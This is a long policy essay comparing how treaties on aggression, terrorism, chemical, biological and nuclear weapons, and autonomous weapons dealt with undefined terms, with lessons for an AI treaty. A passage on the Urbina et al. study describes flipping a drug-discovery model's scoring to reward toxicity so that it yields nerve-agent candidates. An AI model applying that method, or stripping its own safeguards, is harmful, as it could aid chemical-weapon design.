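The dates support him. If the lack of a definition had caused the delay, work should have resumed when the definition was adopted in 1974, but the Commission did not resume for another eight years. In 1978 the Assembly rejected a French amendment that mentioned the link between the code, the definition and a court. In 1980 the Netherlands, the United States, Britain and Canada still opposed the code, now arguing that consensus was unlikely and that a code would add nothing to existing treaties. A 1954 report to the UN General Assembly on the proposed court had already given a plainer reason for caution: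 governments could not normally be relied on to surrender their own nationals for crimes committed as government policy.

Cold War hostility did not by itself prevent governments from defining an international crime. The General Assembly unanimously adopted the Genocide Convention in December 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. The Convention lists five acts, such as killing members of a group, and four kinds of protected group, and it requires an intent to destroy the group in whole or in part. Spiropoulos called it the first international criminal code, limited to a single offence.

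Governments agreed on a definition of genocide by removing what they disputed. They left out political groups, which the Soviet Union and several other states did not want included, and most of what people then called cultural genocide. They could hardly do the same with aggression, because the disputed cases were the ones that mattered. No delegation expected to have to defend a genocide by its own country, but in the autumn of 1956 alone, Britain and France attacked Egypt and the Soviet Union invaded Hungary. Under any usable definition, at least one of these attacks would have been aggression.

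The comparison also shows that a definition achieves little without a court. Scelle said in 1950 that the Convention "might be called a hope, but was not a reality". Its Article VI provided for trial by an international tribunal, but no such tribunal existed until the 1990s, and none convicted anyone until 1998.

The theory that the missing definition was a pretext does not explain everything. The eleven members who voted on Alfaro's text in 1951 were independent experts, none of them from the Soviet bloc, and they still failed to agree on a definition. Three who had drafted their own definitions voted against his. The Rome Statute is stronger evidence, because it put aggression and three defined crimes in the same treaty, before the same governments. The court could try the three defined crimes from 2002, but it could not try aggression until 2018. Part of that delay came from a political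 dispute over the Security Council's role, but states that wanted a working court were also unwilling to let it try leaders for an undefined crime.

Politics therefore better explains why the delay after 1954 lasted so long. The missing definition gave governments that were content to wait a respectable reason to do so, and it became a real obstacle once most of them wanted trials.

The Assembly could have avoided making everything else wait for a definition of aggression. In 1957 it suspended work on the whole code and a court because states disagreed over that one word. When the same dispute arose in 1998, the negotiators of the Rome Statute confined it to a single paragraph, and the Court opened before the dispute was settled. A treaty on AI could follow the later model. Offences for well-understood conduct, such as using a model to build a chemical weapon, would be in force from the start,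 and "loss of control" would be held in reserve until states agree what it means. The risk is that the reserved offence waits as long as aggression did, twenty years from the signing of the Rome Statute.

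## Treaties that went ahead without an agreed definition

Terrorism has been on the General Assembly's agenda since 1972, but states still have not agreed on a definition. They have nevertheless concluded more than a dozen treaties against hijacking, bombing and other acts that terrorists commit. Arms-control negotiators have also worked without agreed definitions, sometimes by banning a material depending on its owner's intended use, and sometimes by using a term without defining it.

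### Banning the acts and leaving out the word

The League of Nations' 1937 convention defined terrorism directly, as criminal acts against a state that are meant to create "a state of terror" in particular people or the public. The definition was partly circular. Only India ratified the convention, which never entered into force.

At the United Nations, governments disagreed about the causes of terrorism as well as its meaning. The United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* reproduces the agenda item's original title, which included a study of the "misery, frustration, grievance and despair" behind such violence. The General Assembly dropped those words in 1991. By then, states had been writing narrower treaties for nearly thirty years.

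The Hague Convention of 1970 deals with hijacking. A person commits the offence if, on board an aircraft in flight, they unlawfully seize or take control of it by force, threats or any other form of intimidation. An aircraft is "in flight" from the moment its external doors close after boarding until someone opens one to let passengers off. The convention does not mention terrorism and requires no political motive, so it applies whether the hijacker wants a ransom, the release of prisoners or a way out of a dictatorship.

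The Hostages Convention of 1979 covers anyone who seizes or detains a person and threatens to kill, injure or keep detaining them to make a third party do something. Its negotiators did have to deal with liberation movements. Article 12 excludes hostage-taking in armed conflicts, including struggles against colonial rule and foreign occupation, but only where the Geneva Conventions already oblige states to prosecute the hostage-taker or hand him over. Delegations could accept this because he would face trial either way.

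The Terrorist Bombings Convention of 1997 uses the disputed word "terrorist" in its title but not in its definition of the offence. The prosecution must prove that the defendant unlawfully and intentionally placed or detonated an explosive or other lethal device in or against a public place, government facility, transport system or piece of infrastructure. It must also prove that the defendant intended to kill, seriously injure or cause extensive destruction that results in, or is likely to result in, major economic loss.

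Financing was harder to define in this way because giving someone money is normally harmless, so the offence has to describe what the money is for. According to the United Nations, a committee began work on a French draft in March 1999, and the General Assembly adopted the treaty on 9 December that year.

Article 2(1) of the *1999 International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* (Centre for International Law, 1999) covers two kinds of act. Paragraph (a) covers offences in the treaties listed in an annex. Paragraph (b) adds other acts that are meant to kill or seriously injure a civilian, or anyone else who is taking no active part in the fighting in an armed conflict. Under paragraph (b), the purpose of the act, "by its nature or context", must be to intimidate a population or to compel a government or international organisation to act or refrain from acting.

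This is a general definition of terrorism, although the treaty does not label it as one. It contains an intended result (death or serious injury), a protected class of victims and a purpose. The words "by its nature or context" let a court infer the purpose from what happened, so the prosecution does not need a confession or manifesto. A financier is guilty if he unlawfully and wilfully provides or collects money, intending or knowing that someone will use it for such an act, even if nobody ever spends it. Article 4 requires every member state to make this a crime under its domestic law, and Article 6 requires states to rule out political or religious justifications.

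States still disagreed about liberation movements after agreeing on the text. When Egypt, Jordan and Syria joined the convention, they declared that they did not regard armed resistance to foreign occupation as terrorism under paragraph (b), and several other governments objected. The definition has worked for undisputed cases, and states have kept their own views on the rest.

A term the convention does define has also caused trouble. Article 1 defines "funds" as "assets of every kind, whether tangible or intangible", which sounds broad enough to include weapons. Ukraine argued before the International Court of Justice that Russia had breached the convention by failing to stop the supply of weapons and money to armed groups in eastern Ukraine. In January 2024 the Court held that "funds" means resources provided for their financial value and excludes weapons. It read the definition narrowly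 because the rest of the convention deals with bank accounts and similar financial matters. The only breach of the convention it found was Russia's failure to investigate some of Ukraine's allegations about financing.

The main weakness of banning specific acts is that drafters tend to cover the last attack. Palestinian gunmen seized the cruise ship *Achille Lauro* in 1985, and a convention on ships followed in 1988. No treaty specifically made it an offence to use an airliner as a weapon until the Beijing Convention of 2010, nine years after the attacks of 11 September. The 1970 hijacking offence required the hijacker to be on board, so it did not cover someone who took over an aircraft's controls remotely. A 2010 protocol removed that requirement and added seizure "by any technological means".

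In a debate summarised in the United Nations' *National, Regional, International Efforts Crucial in Combating Global Threat Of Terrorism*, Haiti's delegate counted 19 universal and 36 regional instruments against terrorism and considered them sufficient.

### The comprehensive convention that never arrived

India proposed a single convention against all international terrorism in 1996. That December, the General Assembly set up a committee that later took on the work. The committee's most recent text is in the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee established by General Assembly resolution 51/210* (2013). Draft Article 2 defines the offence more broadly than the financing convention does. It covers death or serious injury to any person, serious damage to property or the environment, and damage likely to cause major economic loss, in each case where the purpose is to intimidate a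 population or compel a government or international organisation.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about draft Article 3, which specifies whose conduct the convention leaves to other law. In 2002, the coordinator of the negotiations proposed excluding the activities of "armed forces" during an armed conflict. The Organization of the Islamic Conference, an association of mostly Muslim states, wanted to exclude those of "the parties" to a conflict, "including in situations of foreign occupation".

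Suppose an organised group fighting an occupying army blows up a bus full of civilians. The Islamic states' text would leave the attack to the laws of war because the group is a party to the conflict. Whether the group counts as "armed forces" is debatable, since the term usually suggests a state's army but a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines it more widely. Under either text, the bombers could be tried for a war crime. The delegations are therefore arguing largely about who will be called a terrorist and which treaty's extradition rules will apply.

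A second clause concerns a state's soldiers when they act outside an armed conflict. The coordinator would exclude their official activities so far as other rules of international law govern them. The Islamic states would exclude those activities only so far as they comply with international law, so soldiers who acted unlawfully could count as terrorists. Cuba wanted to go further and add an offence for people who direct a state's troops to commit such acts.

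In 2007 the coordinator offered a compromise that kept the "armed forces" wording but stated that excluded acts remain punishable under other laws. By April 2013 she found delegations well disposed but reluctant to take the final steps. The committee's 2013 text is its latest, and a working group has used it since. The working group's Sri Lankan chair, Pieris, reported in *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* (2024) that speakers still wanted to separate terrorism from peoples' right to self-determination and to keep military forces out of the convention. He had offered delegations his own definition to consider.

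The working group met twice in the autumn of 2025 and again reached no agreement. Some delegations thought that even calling a conference to negotiate the treaty might be premature because states were so far apart on key concepts, and the General Assembly passed the matter to its next session. The new round opened on 5 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* page for that session. A day later, an Indian member of parliament, Biplab Kumar Deb, called for early adoption of the convention, The New Indian Express reported in *India pushes early adoption of anti-terror convention, seeks accountability for Pahalgam attack* (2026). The newspaper, which reports from India's perspective, blames the delay on countries that want to exempt "freedom fighters".

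India has also asked for a planned convention on crimes against humanity to cover terrorist atrocities of sufficient gravity. Its delegate made the request on 12 October 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Terrorist Acts Meeting Threshold Should Be Treated As Crimes Against Humanity* (2026), and states are due to negotiate the convention at a conference in 2028. A similar attempt failed in 1998, when most delegations at the Rome conference opposed giving the International Criminal Court power over terrorism. *Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* (2000), an article in a German law journal, attributes their opposition partly to the political problems of defining terrorism.

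The description of the forbidden act has changed little during these talks and closely resembles wording that states accepted in 1999, so the search for a definition only partly explains the difficulty. Drafters of an AI treaty could likewise agree on a forbidden act and then struggle to agree on whether it applied to their own states' armies and intelligence services.

### Defining a weapon by its purpose

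Many materials used in biological and chemical weapons also have ordinary uses. Vaccine makers need dangerous viruses, and a ban on every poison would close much of the chemical industry. Negotiators solved this with the general purpose criterion, a drafting method that bans a thing for every purpose except listed lawful ones.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bars states from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring or retaining biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bars weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. The convention does not define "biological agent" or list diseases, so it applies equally to viruses engineered in the future.

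The Biological Weapons Convention defines what it bans by purpose, which an inspector cannot see, and it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1975 and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. In 1979 an anthrax leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people, and the government blamed contaminated meat until Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. A better definition would not have helped, because the programme was illegal under any reading of the convention.

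The wording of the Biological Weapons Convention mattered in an American case. In September 2001, The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet and tested how well it worked. Some government lawyers thought the defensive purpose made this lawful. Others pointed out that the clause on weapons and equipment, unlike the one on agents, has no express exception for protective work.

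The Chemical Weapons Convention is more detailed. Under Article II(1)(a), toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and then only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes, listed in Article II(9), include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on poisoning people, and law enforcement.

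Phosgene, for example, killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, and today manufacturers use it in huge amounts to make polyurethane foam and polycarbonate plastic. Even one kilogram is a chemical weapon if a man makes it to kill his neighbours, but thousands of tonnes are not if a factory turns them into plastic. If the factory's owner claims to make plastic but stores far more phosgene than the plant could ever consume, an inspector can use the test of types and quantities to doubt the claim without knowing what the owner intends.

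The convention also has an annex that lists chemicals in three schedules. These determine which chemicals states must declare and which sites inspectors may routinely visit, but people often mistake them for the definition of a chemical weapon. Schedule 1 lists agents such as sarin, which have hardly any peaceful use. Schedule 3 lists chemicals that industry makes in bulk, including phosgene. A state must declare a site if a plant there made more than 30 tonnes of phosgene in the previous year, and routine inspections can follow if the site's output of Schedule 3 chemicals exceeds 200 tonnes. The man with one kilogram is far below both thresholds but is still breaking the ban.

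The convention bans chemical weapons even when the schedules do not list the chemical used. The schedules omit chlorine, for example, because waterworks everywhere use it. But in January 2023 investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the convention's inspectorate, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped chlorine cylinders on Douma in 2018 and killed 43 people. States added the Soviet nerve agents known as Novichoks to Schedule 1 only after the Salisbury poisoning of 2018, but the agents were already chemical weapons under the convention.

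A criminal court may find the same breadth hard to accept. After Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her husband had made her friend pregnant, she spread two toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob at least 24 times. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the American statute that implements the convention. That statute copies the convention's definition, which does not include revenge among the permitted purposes.

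In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices of the US Supreme Court ruled in Bond's favour, but for different reasons. Six held that the federal chemical weapons statute did not cover her conduct, because Congress would have spoken more clearly if it had wanted to make a local assault a federal chemical weapons case, and because nobody would ordinarily call what she used a chemical weapon. Justice Scalia thought that the statute's definition plainly covered her conduct, but that the statute was unconstitutional as applied to her. A general purpose criterion sets no minimum level of harm. This is sensible for controlling stockpiles, but it means that a criminal statute using the criterion can cover an injury as minor as a burnt thumb as well as the use of nerve gas.

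Drafters could write the criterion into an AI law by banning the training, possession or use of a model for any purpose outside a lawful list. The rule would then cover systems that nobody has invented yet. But software has no good counterpart to the test of whether types and quantities fit a lawful purpose, which is important in practice for chemicals. A factory uses up its phosgene in production, so a surplus is suspicious. A hospital and someone planning a poisoning can both use the same copy of a general-purpose model, and making another copy costs almost nothing.

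*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment that illustrates the difficulty. The American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had a program that proposed molecules for new drugs and penalized toxicity. Its researchers changed the scoring to reward toxicity, and within six hours the program had generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX. They did this for a conference on threats from new technology, which is a protective purpose, but a criminal could have run the same program with the same change.

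Evidence of purpose would therefore have to come from what the user asked for, what data he added and what he did with the answers. A prosecutor can often obtain such evidence about a particular person after the event, but a treaty inspector who has only the model would learn much less.

### Nuclear weapons and nuclear explosions

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 does not define its central term, "nuclear weapon". Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". Article IX defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that exploded such a device before 1 January 1967, but no article defines the device itself. The drafters could have copied the definition in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American states had signed a year earlier. It defines a nuclear weapon as a device that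 can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and has characteristics suited to warlike use.

Leaving "nuclear weapon" undefined has done little damage, because a finished bomb is hard to confuse with anything else. The treaty also covers "other nuclear explosive devices", which removes the most obvious excuse, that a device is meant for peaceful work such as digging canals. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check compliance, mostly avoids the question by measuring nuclear material, so it can report that material is missing without deciding whether anyone has built a weapon. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb.

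The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines neither "nuclear weapon" nor "manufacture", and the lack of a definition of "manufacture" has mattered more. William Foster, who headed the American arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that building a prototype would breach the treaty, but that enriching uranium for a civil programme would not alone be a breach. Iran has defended its enrichment as civil for over twenty years. A definition of "nuclear weapon" would not have settled the dispute, because Iran was accused of working towards a bomb.

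The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a more problematic gap. Article I forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but the treaty sets no minimum yield for a nuclear explosion. Weapons laboratories use chemical explosives to compress plutonium and study how it behaves. In a subcritical experiment, the plutonium never sustains a chain reaction. Hydronuclear experiments briefly produce a self-sustaining chain reaction, but it may release less energy than the surrounding chemical explosives.

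During the negotiations, American officials at first wanted to permit nuclear yields of up to about four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT, while France and Russia wanted much higher limits. In August 1995 France and the United States both endorsed a ban at any yield, now known as the zero-yield standard. The American negotiators had decided against a technical definition because they thought it unnecessary and likely to cause problems. It would have required governments to discuss secret experiments in detail, and laboratories could have treated any number in it as the limit of what was allowed.

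The phrase "zero yield" therefore appears in governments' statements but not in the treaty. American opponents of ratification have argued that Russia, and possibly China, apply a looser standard. Supporters reply that the negotiating history is clear, and that Russian officials told their parliament in 2000 that hydronuclear tests would contradict the treaty. In May 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard, which Russia denied.

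The United States itself added to the confusion in late 2025. President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and three days later his energy secretary said the planned tests were not nuclear explosions.

The zero-yield reading of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty must still allow some experiments that release nuclear energy. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California used lasers to fuse a pellet of hydrogen fuel and released 3.15 megajoules, equal to about 0.75 kilograms of TNT. The American government regards laser fusion as lawful. It would regard a hydronuclear test with half that yield as a breach, because the test involves a runaway chain reaction in an explosive device. The distinction is reasonable, but Article I does not state it.

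Monitoring cannot resolve the dispute. The treaty's seismic stations are good at detecting an ordinary weapons test, but they would not detect a chain reaction inside a steel vessel that released as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. Inspectors could visit a suspected site only once the treaty is in force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. Eight of them have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

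The undefined wording has, however, been clear enough for large explosions, even though the treaty is not in force. North Korea is the only country that has openly carried out a nuclear test since 1998.

### When an undefined term does no harm

Judging by these treaties, drafters might safely leave a term undefined when people can physically recognise the object, when the duty falls on states and no individual faces trial, or when an inspectorate can settle doubtful cases. None of these conditions is sufficient in every case, and some matter more than others.

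Physical recognisability seems to be the most important factor. It explains why nobody argues about whether a finished warhead is a nuclear weapon, and why the test ban has trouble only with explosions too small to detect. It can even make an undefined term tolerable in criminal law. Under section 47 of Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, making or possessing a nuclear weapon carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The section doesn't define "nuclear weapon", except to include explosive devices not intended as weapons, but it is hard to imagine a defendant who could honestly claim he had no warning.

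Disagreement over an undefined term does less harm when a treaty places the duty on states, because governments can negotiate over what the term means. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit but does not define what that means. When the Soviet Union tested a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit, the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, accepted in November 1967 that it would not breach the treaty. The missing definition caused no crisis because the United States chose not to dispute the matter. A prosecutor may still be unable to use a term that diplomats accept, as "aggression" showed.

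An inspectorate is useful if it can measure something. Nuclear inspectors can measure plutonium in kilograms, and chemical inspectors can compare a factory's stocks with its production. Neither body makes the final decision on whether a state has broken its treaty, but both can turn a dispute about what the treaty means into one about facts. An inspectorate for "loss of control" would first have to decide what to measure, and in doing so it would write the definition that the treaty lacked.

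Model weights, the numbers that a trained AI system uses to produce its answers, do not meet the condition of recognisability. They are stored in a computer file, and a file that can help design a pathogen looks much like one that cannot. Testing reveals some of what a model can do, but how much depends on how skilfully the testers question it. Later users may also find abilities the testers missed, or remove the safeguards by further training. Most other software does not meet the condition either. The data centres used to train large models are easier to recognise because they are big and use a lot of electricity.

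An AI treaty could, on paper, meet the condition about states by addressing only governments. But private companies build most of the leading models, and one person can carry away a copy on a portable drive, so juries would still have to apply the undefined word under national criminal law.

No international inspectorate has the power to examine AI models. States could create one, so this condition depends more on political will than on the nature of software. Until they do, a treaty that left "dangerous model" undefined would meet at most the condition about states. A limit on large data centres could use looser wording, because inspectors can find a data centre and measure its power use.

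## Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of talks on what to ban

Diplomats have spent longer on a proposed ban on autonomous weapons than on any other proposed ban on a use of AI. Once a person has switched them on, these weapons find and attack targets without anyone approving each strike. Some rely on AI, while others use much simpler electronics. In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss them, and they first met to do so in Geneva in May 2014. The parties agreed on a description of the weapons in September 2026, but eleven weeks later they could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty about them.

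The convention dates from 1980. States add protocols to it, each covering one kind of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

### From a definition to a "working characterization"

Informal expert meetings ran from 2014 to 2016, when the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Some governments favoured definitions so demanding that no weapon in service met them. A British doctrine note of 2011 called a system autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction". China's 2018 position paper listed five features, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. The Pentagon had used a much broader definition since 2012, which covered any weapon that could select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

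Because the definition would determine whose arsenal a treaty affected, delegations could use the debate over the term to fight over the ban itself, as they had with "aggression". Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) notes that the group affirmed eleven guiding principles despite the delay over a definition.

In 2023 the parties asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then introduced a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of talks. The November 2024 version treated human control and judgement as essential, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By 2025 the text had five parts, and the chair called the first "A Working Characterization", according to the Permanent Representation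 of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* (2025).

A characterization describes what delegates are discussing without setting the limits of a legal rule. The December 2025 version expressly allowed states to modify it later and to exclude certain types of system, which made it easier for governments to accept. A criminal court could hardly apply it, because a defendant could argue that his weapon was of a type that states might still exclude.

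### What each word covers

The *Rolling text* (2025) from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) describes such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The system "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" while it carries out those tasks.

The word "lethal" excludes very little, because a sub-paragraph also covers systems that can be used merely to injure people or destroy objects. At most, the word excludes devices that could not kill anyone, such as one that fires only nets. In August 2026, some delegations were still asking the chair to add lethality to the description itself.

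To "identify" is roughly to recognise something as a target. Campaigners usually speak instead of weapons that "select and engage" targets. Adding "identify" may exclude weapons that react to any contact, such as a pressure mine, which explodes under a soldier or a child without recognising either as a target. South Africa proposed the words "positively identify" on 31 August 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Its delegate wanted more certainty and clearer accountability. The addition could have had the opposite effect, because a crude weapon that fires at anything warm cannot positively identify a target and so would have fallen outside the characterization and the rules.

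"Select" means choosing among possible targets, which excludes an ordinary guided missile that follows the aircraft a pilot locked on to. "Engage" means carrying out the attack. The draft joins the three verbs with "and", so it covers only systems that perform all three tasks. Israel's Gospel software proposes targets to officers, so it is not covered as long as people order the strikes. If an army connected such a program to launchers and let it fire, the combined system would be covered.

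The words "without intervention" apply only to those tasks. Someone who programs a weapon to attack tanks in a certain valley before noon has set its parameters, but under another sub-paragraph, this does not exclude the weapon from the characterization. The text does not define how much intervention is enough, which makes it difficult to classify a weapon whose operator has a few seconds to cancel a strike that will otherwise go ahead.

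The text agreed in September 2026 helps with that case because its test is what a system "is capable of". Hours before the group adopted the text, the chair read out the delegations' understanding that neither a system's intended purpose nor its primary function matters under this phrase. The group had considered proposals framed in those terms and not adopted them. A weapon that can complete an attack if the operator does nothing would seem to qualify, even if the operator can cancel the attack.

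A capability test is nearly the reverse of the general purpose criterion in the chemical and biological weapons treaties, which is based on what the owner intends. Inspectors can apply a capability test more easily because a machine is easier to examine than a motive. But the test also covers many weapons that nobody wants to ban.

### A gun, a loitering munition and a drone

The Phalanx gun has protected warships from missiles since 1980. Its radar finds an incoming missile, its computer assesses whether it is a threat, and in automatic mode the gun fires without a sailor pressing anything. The Phalanx therefore identifies, selects and engages targets. It fires at objects and only in defence, but neither fact excludes it, and the capability test covers it even when the crew has switched it to manual mode.

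A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, homes in on radar signals without an operator, so the characterization clearly covers it. Many newer models send video to a soldier who picks the target. The characterization doesn't cover these unless they can also attack without the soldier.

Drones with automatic target recognition are harder to classify. If a pilot sees a tank on his screen and locks on to it, and software steers the last kilometre after jamming has cut the radio link, the drone falls outside the definition because the pilot identified and selected the target. It falls inside if the software can search for tanks and attack one it has found. When delegations asked about the phrase "specific group of targets", the chair said it meant a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the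 attack had themselves determined, such as a particular formation. So if an officer designates a column of six tanks and the drone picks which of them to hit, the drone is apparently outside the definition. If he tells it to attack any tank in the valley, it is inside, because he has named only a class of target.

The last two drones may differ only by a setting or a software update. Under a capability test, an army could bring thousands of drones within the characterization overnight by installing new code.

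The same characterization covers the Phalanx and the tank-hunting drone, but it does not make either illegal. The chair's text had two tiers, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. France told the meeting on 31 August that it could support the characterization because it left open which restrictions would follow.

The prohibitions in the December draft have little substance. One forbids the use of autonomous weapons that are "incapable of being used in compliance with" international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict. This is close to circular, since using such a weapon is already unlawful. Another forbids use where the weapon's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires. This is more useful because a commander could ask his engineers about those effects before an attack.

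In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a sharper rule that would ban systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty, so courts and armies would have decades of practice to draw on. The rule would still allow the Phalanx and the Harpy but would ban a drone that hunts infantry.

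### "Meaningful human control" and its rivals

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, and Human Rights Watch still use it. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to ensure such control, and in August 2026 the African states in the convention asked for "meaningful human involvement" in decisions to use force. The United States has preferred the word "judgment" to "control". Pentagon policy since 2012 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which may allow a commander to exercise judgment when launching the weapon and leave later decisions to the machine.

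The chair's December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which offered something to each camp. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that participants debated the phrase's meaning in September 2025. Still, 42 states declared at the same session that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. A year later Brazil, speaking for 39 parties including France, Germany and Pakistan, endorsed "human judgment and control".

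Delegations also disagreed about whether "judgment" or "control" should come first. The African group wanted judgment to come before control and inform it. Britain favoured "control and human judgment", arguing that people exercise judgment while states put measures of control over their systems. Türkiye's delegate used Britain's order when referring to the final text. In that order, "human" describes only the judgment, so a government could argue that a software limit is enough control. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its form. The programme for the final session, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), lists a side event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

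"Meaningful" and "context-appropriate" are matters of degree, and a prosecutor would struggle with either. The measures listed beneath the phrase in the December draft are more promising. Under them, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can make by itself. States should also ensure that someone can deactivate the system in time and that, without human intervention, it cannot significantly change its own mission, for instance through machine learning during the mission.

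A Phalanx crew can meet most of these conditions, since the gun covers a small area around the ship and the crew can switch it off. Harpy's users would have to restrict where and for how long it circles, because an enemy may move a radar next to a hospital. A drone that kept learning in flight could fail the condition on changing its mission. But the draft sets no numerical limits, such as hours or kilometres. A criminal statute could set them for a particular weapon, but it could hardly use the same figures for all three.

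### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group's mandate ended on Friday 4 September 2026. That afternoon the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice in which a meeting that runs past midnight is still treated as ending on its scheduled last day. Delegates adopted the report by consensus in the early hours of Saturday, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years.

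The chair presented the report the following week, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report's elements begin with the characterization, affirm that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and set out related prohibitions. They require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with that law, and specify how people exercise them. The remaining elements cover risk reduction over a weapon's life cycle, responsibility and accountability.

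In the last week of negotiations, states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version no longer refers to design and development or to ethical considerations, and it covers only humanitarian law, where earlier drafts had covered all international law. It also omits references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The Red Cross had urged delegations in August to keep the requirement containing those four terms. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

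The most serious loss for anyone who hopes to copy this text in an AI treaty is probably "design and development". A rule on design can stop a dangerous system before anyone has it, so the law doesn't have to wait until someone fires, which is when a rule on use applies.

The Red Cross was also troubled by the earlier deletion of a limit that confined autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other things become military objectives only through their use. A civilian bus is a military objective while it carries troops, but it may be carrying schoolchildren by the time the weapon strikes.

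Türkiye joined the consensus but issued a long statement setting out what it had not agreed to. It said that the elements create no new obligations, that "must" only restates duties a state already has, and that human control does not mean constant direct control. It added that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding treaty. Governments had similarly accepted the wording of the 1974 definition of aggression and then recorded their own interpretations.

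### The review conference

The convention's parties hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Support for a treaty had grown quickly. By September, 76 states wanted to move to negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. In October, with the support of 163 states, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The Assembly can decide by majority, but its resolutions do not bind the parties to the convention.

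Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations asked for a mandate to complete the negotiations in one year.

The conference ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), negotiators spent hours of the last night on a few words, and diplomats told reporters that some formal sessions had been cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure. The procedural dispute also prevented the parties from carrying out a planned review of how well states were applying the existing protocols.

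The outcome was a new mandate for the expert group covering 2027 and 2028. The group will draw up an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the parties now had a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported the replacement word as "develop", which may be only a difference in translation. The choice of verb probably matters less than the delegations' efforts suggest. In 1996 the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on terrorist bombings, and the treaty was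 ready a year later. However, that mandate specified a convention, while the new one leaves the legal form open.

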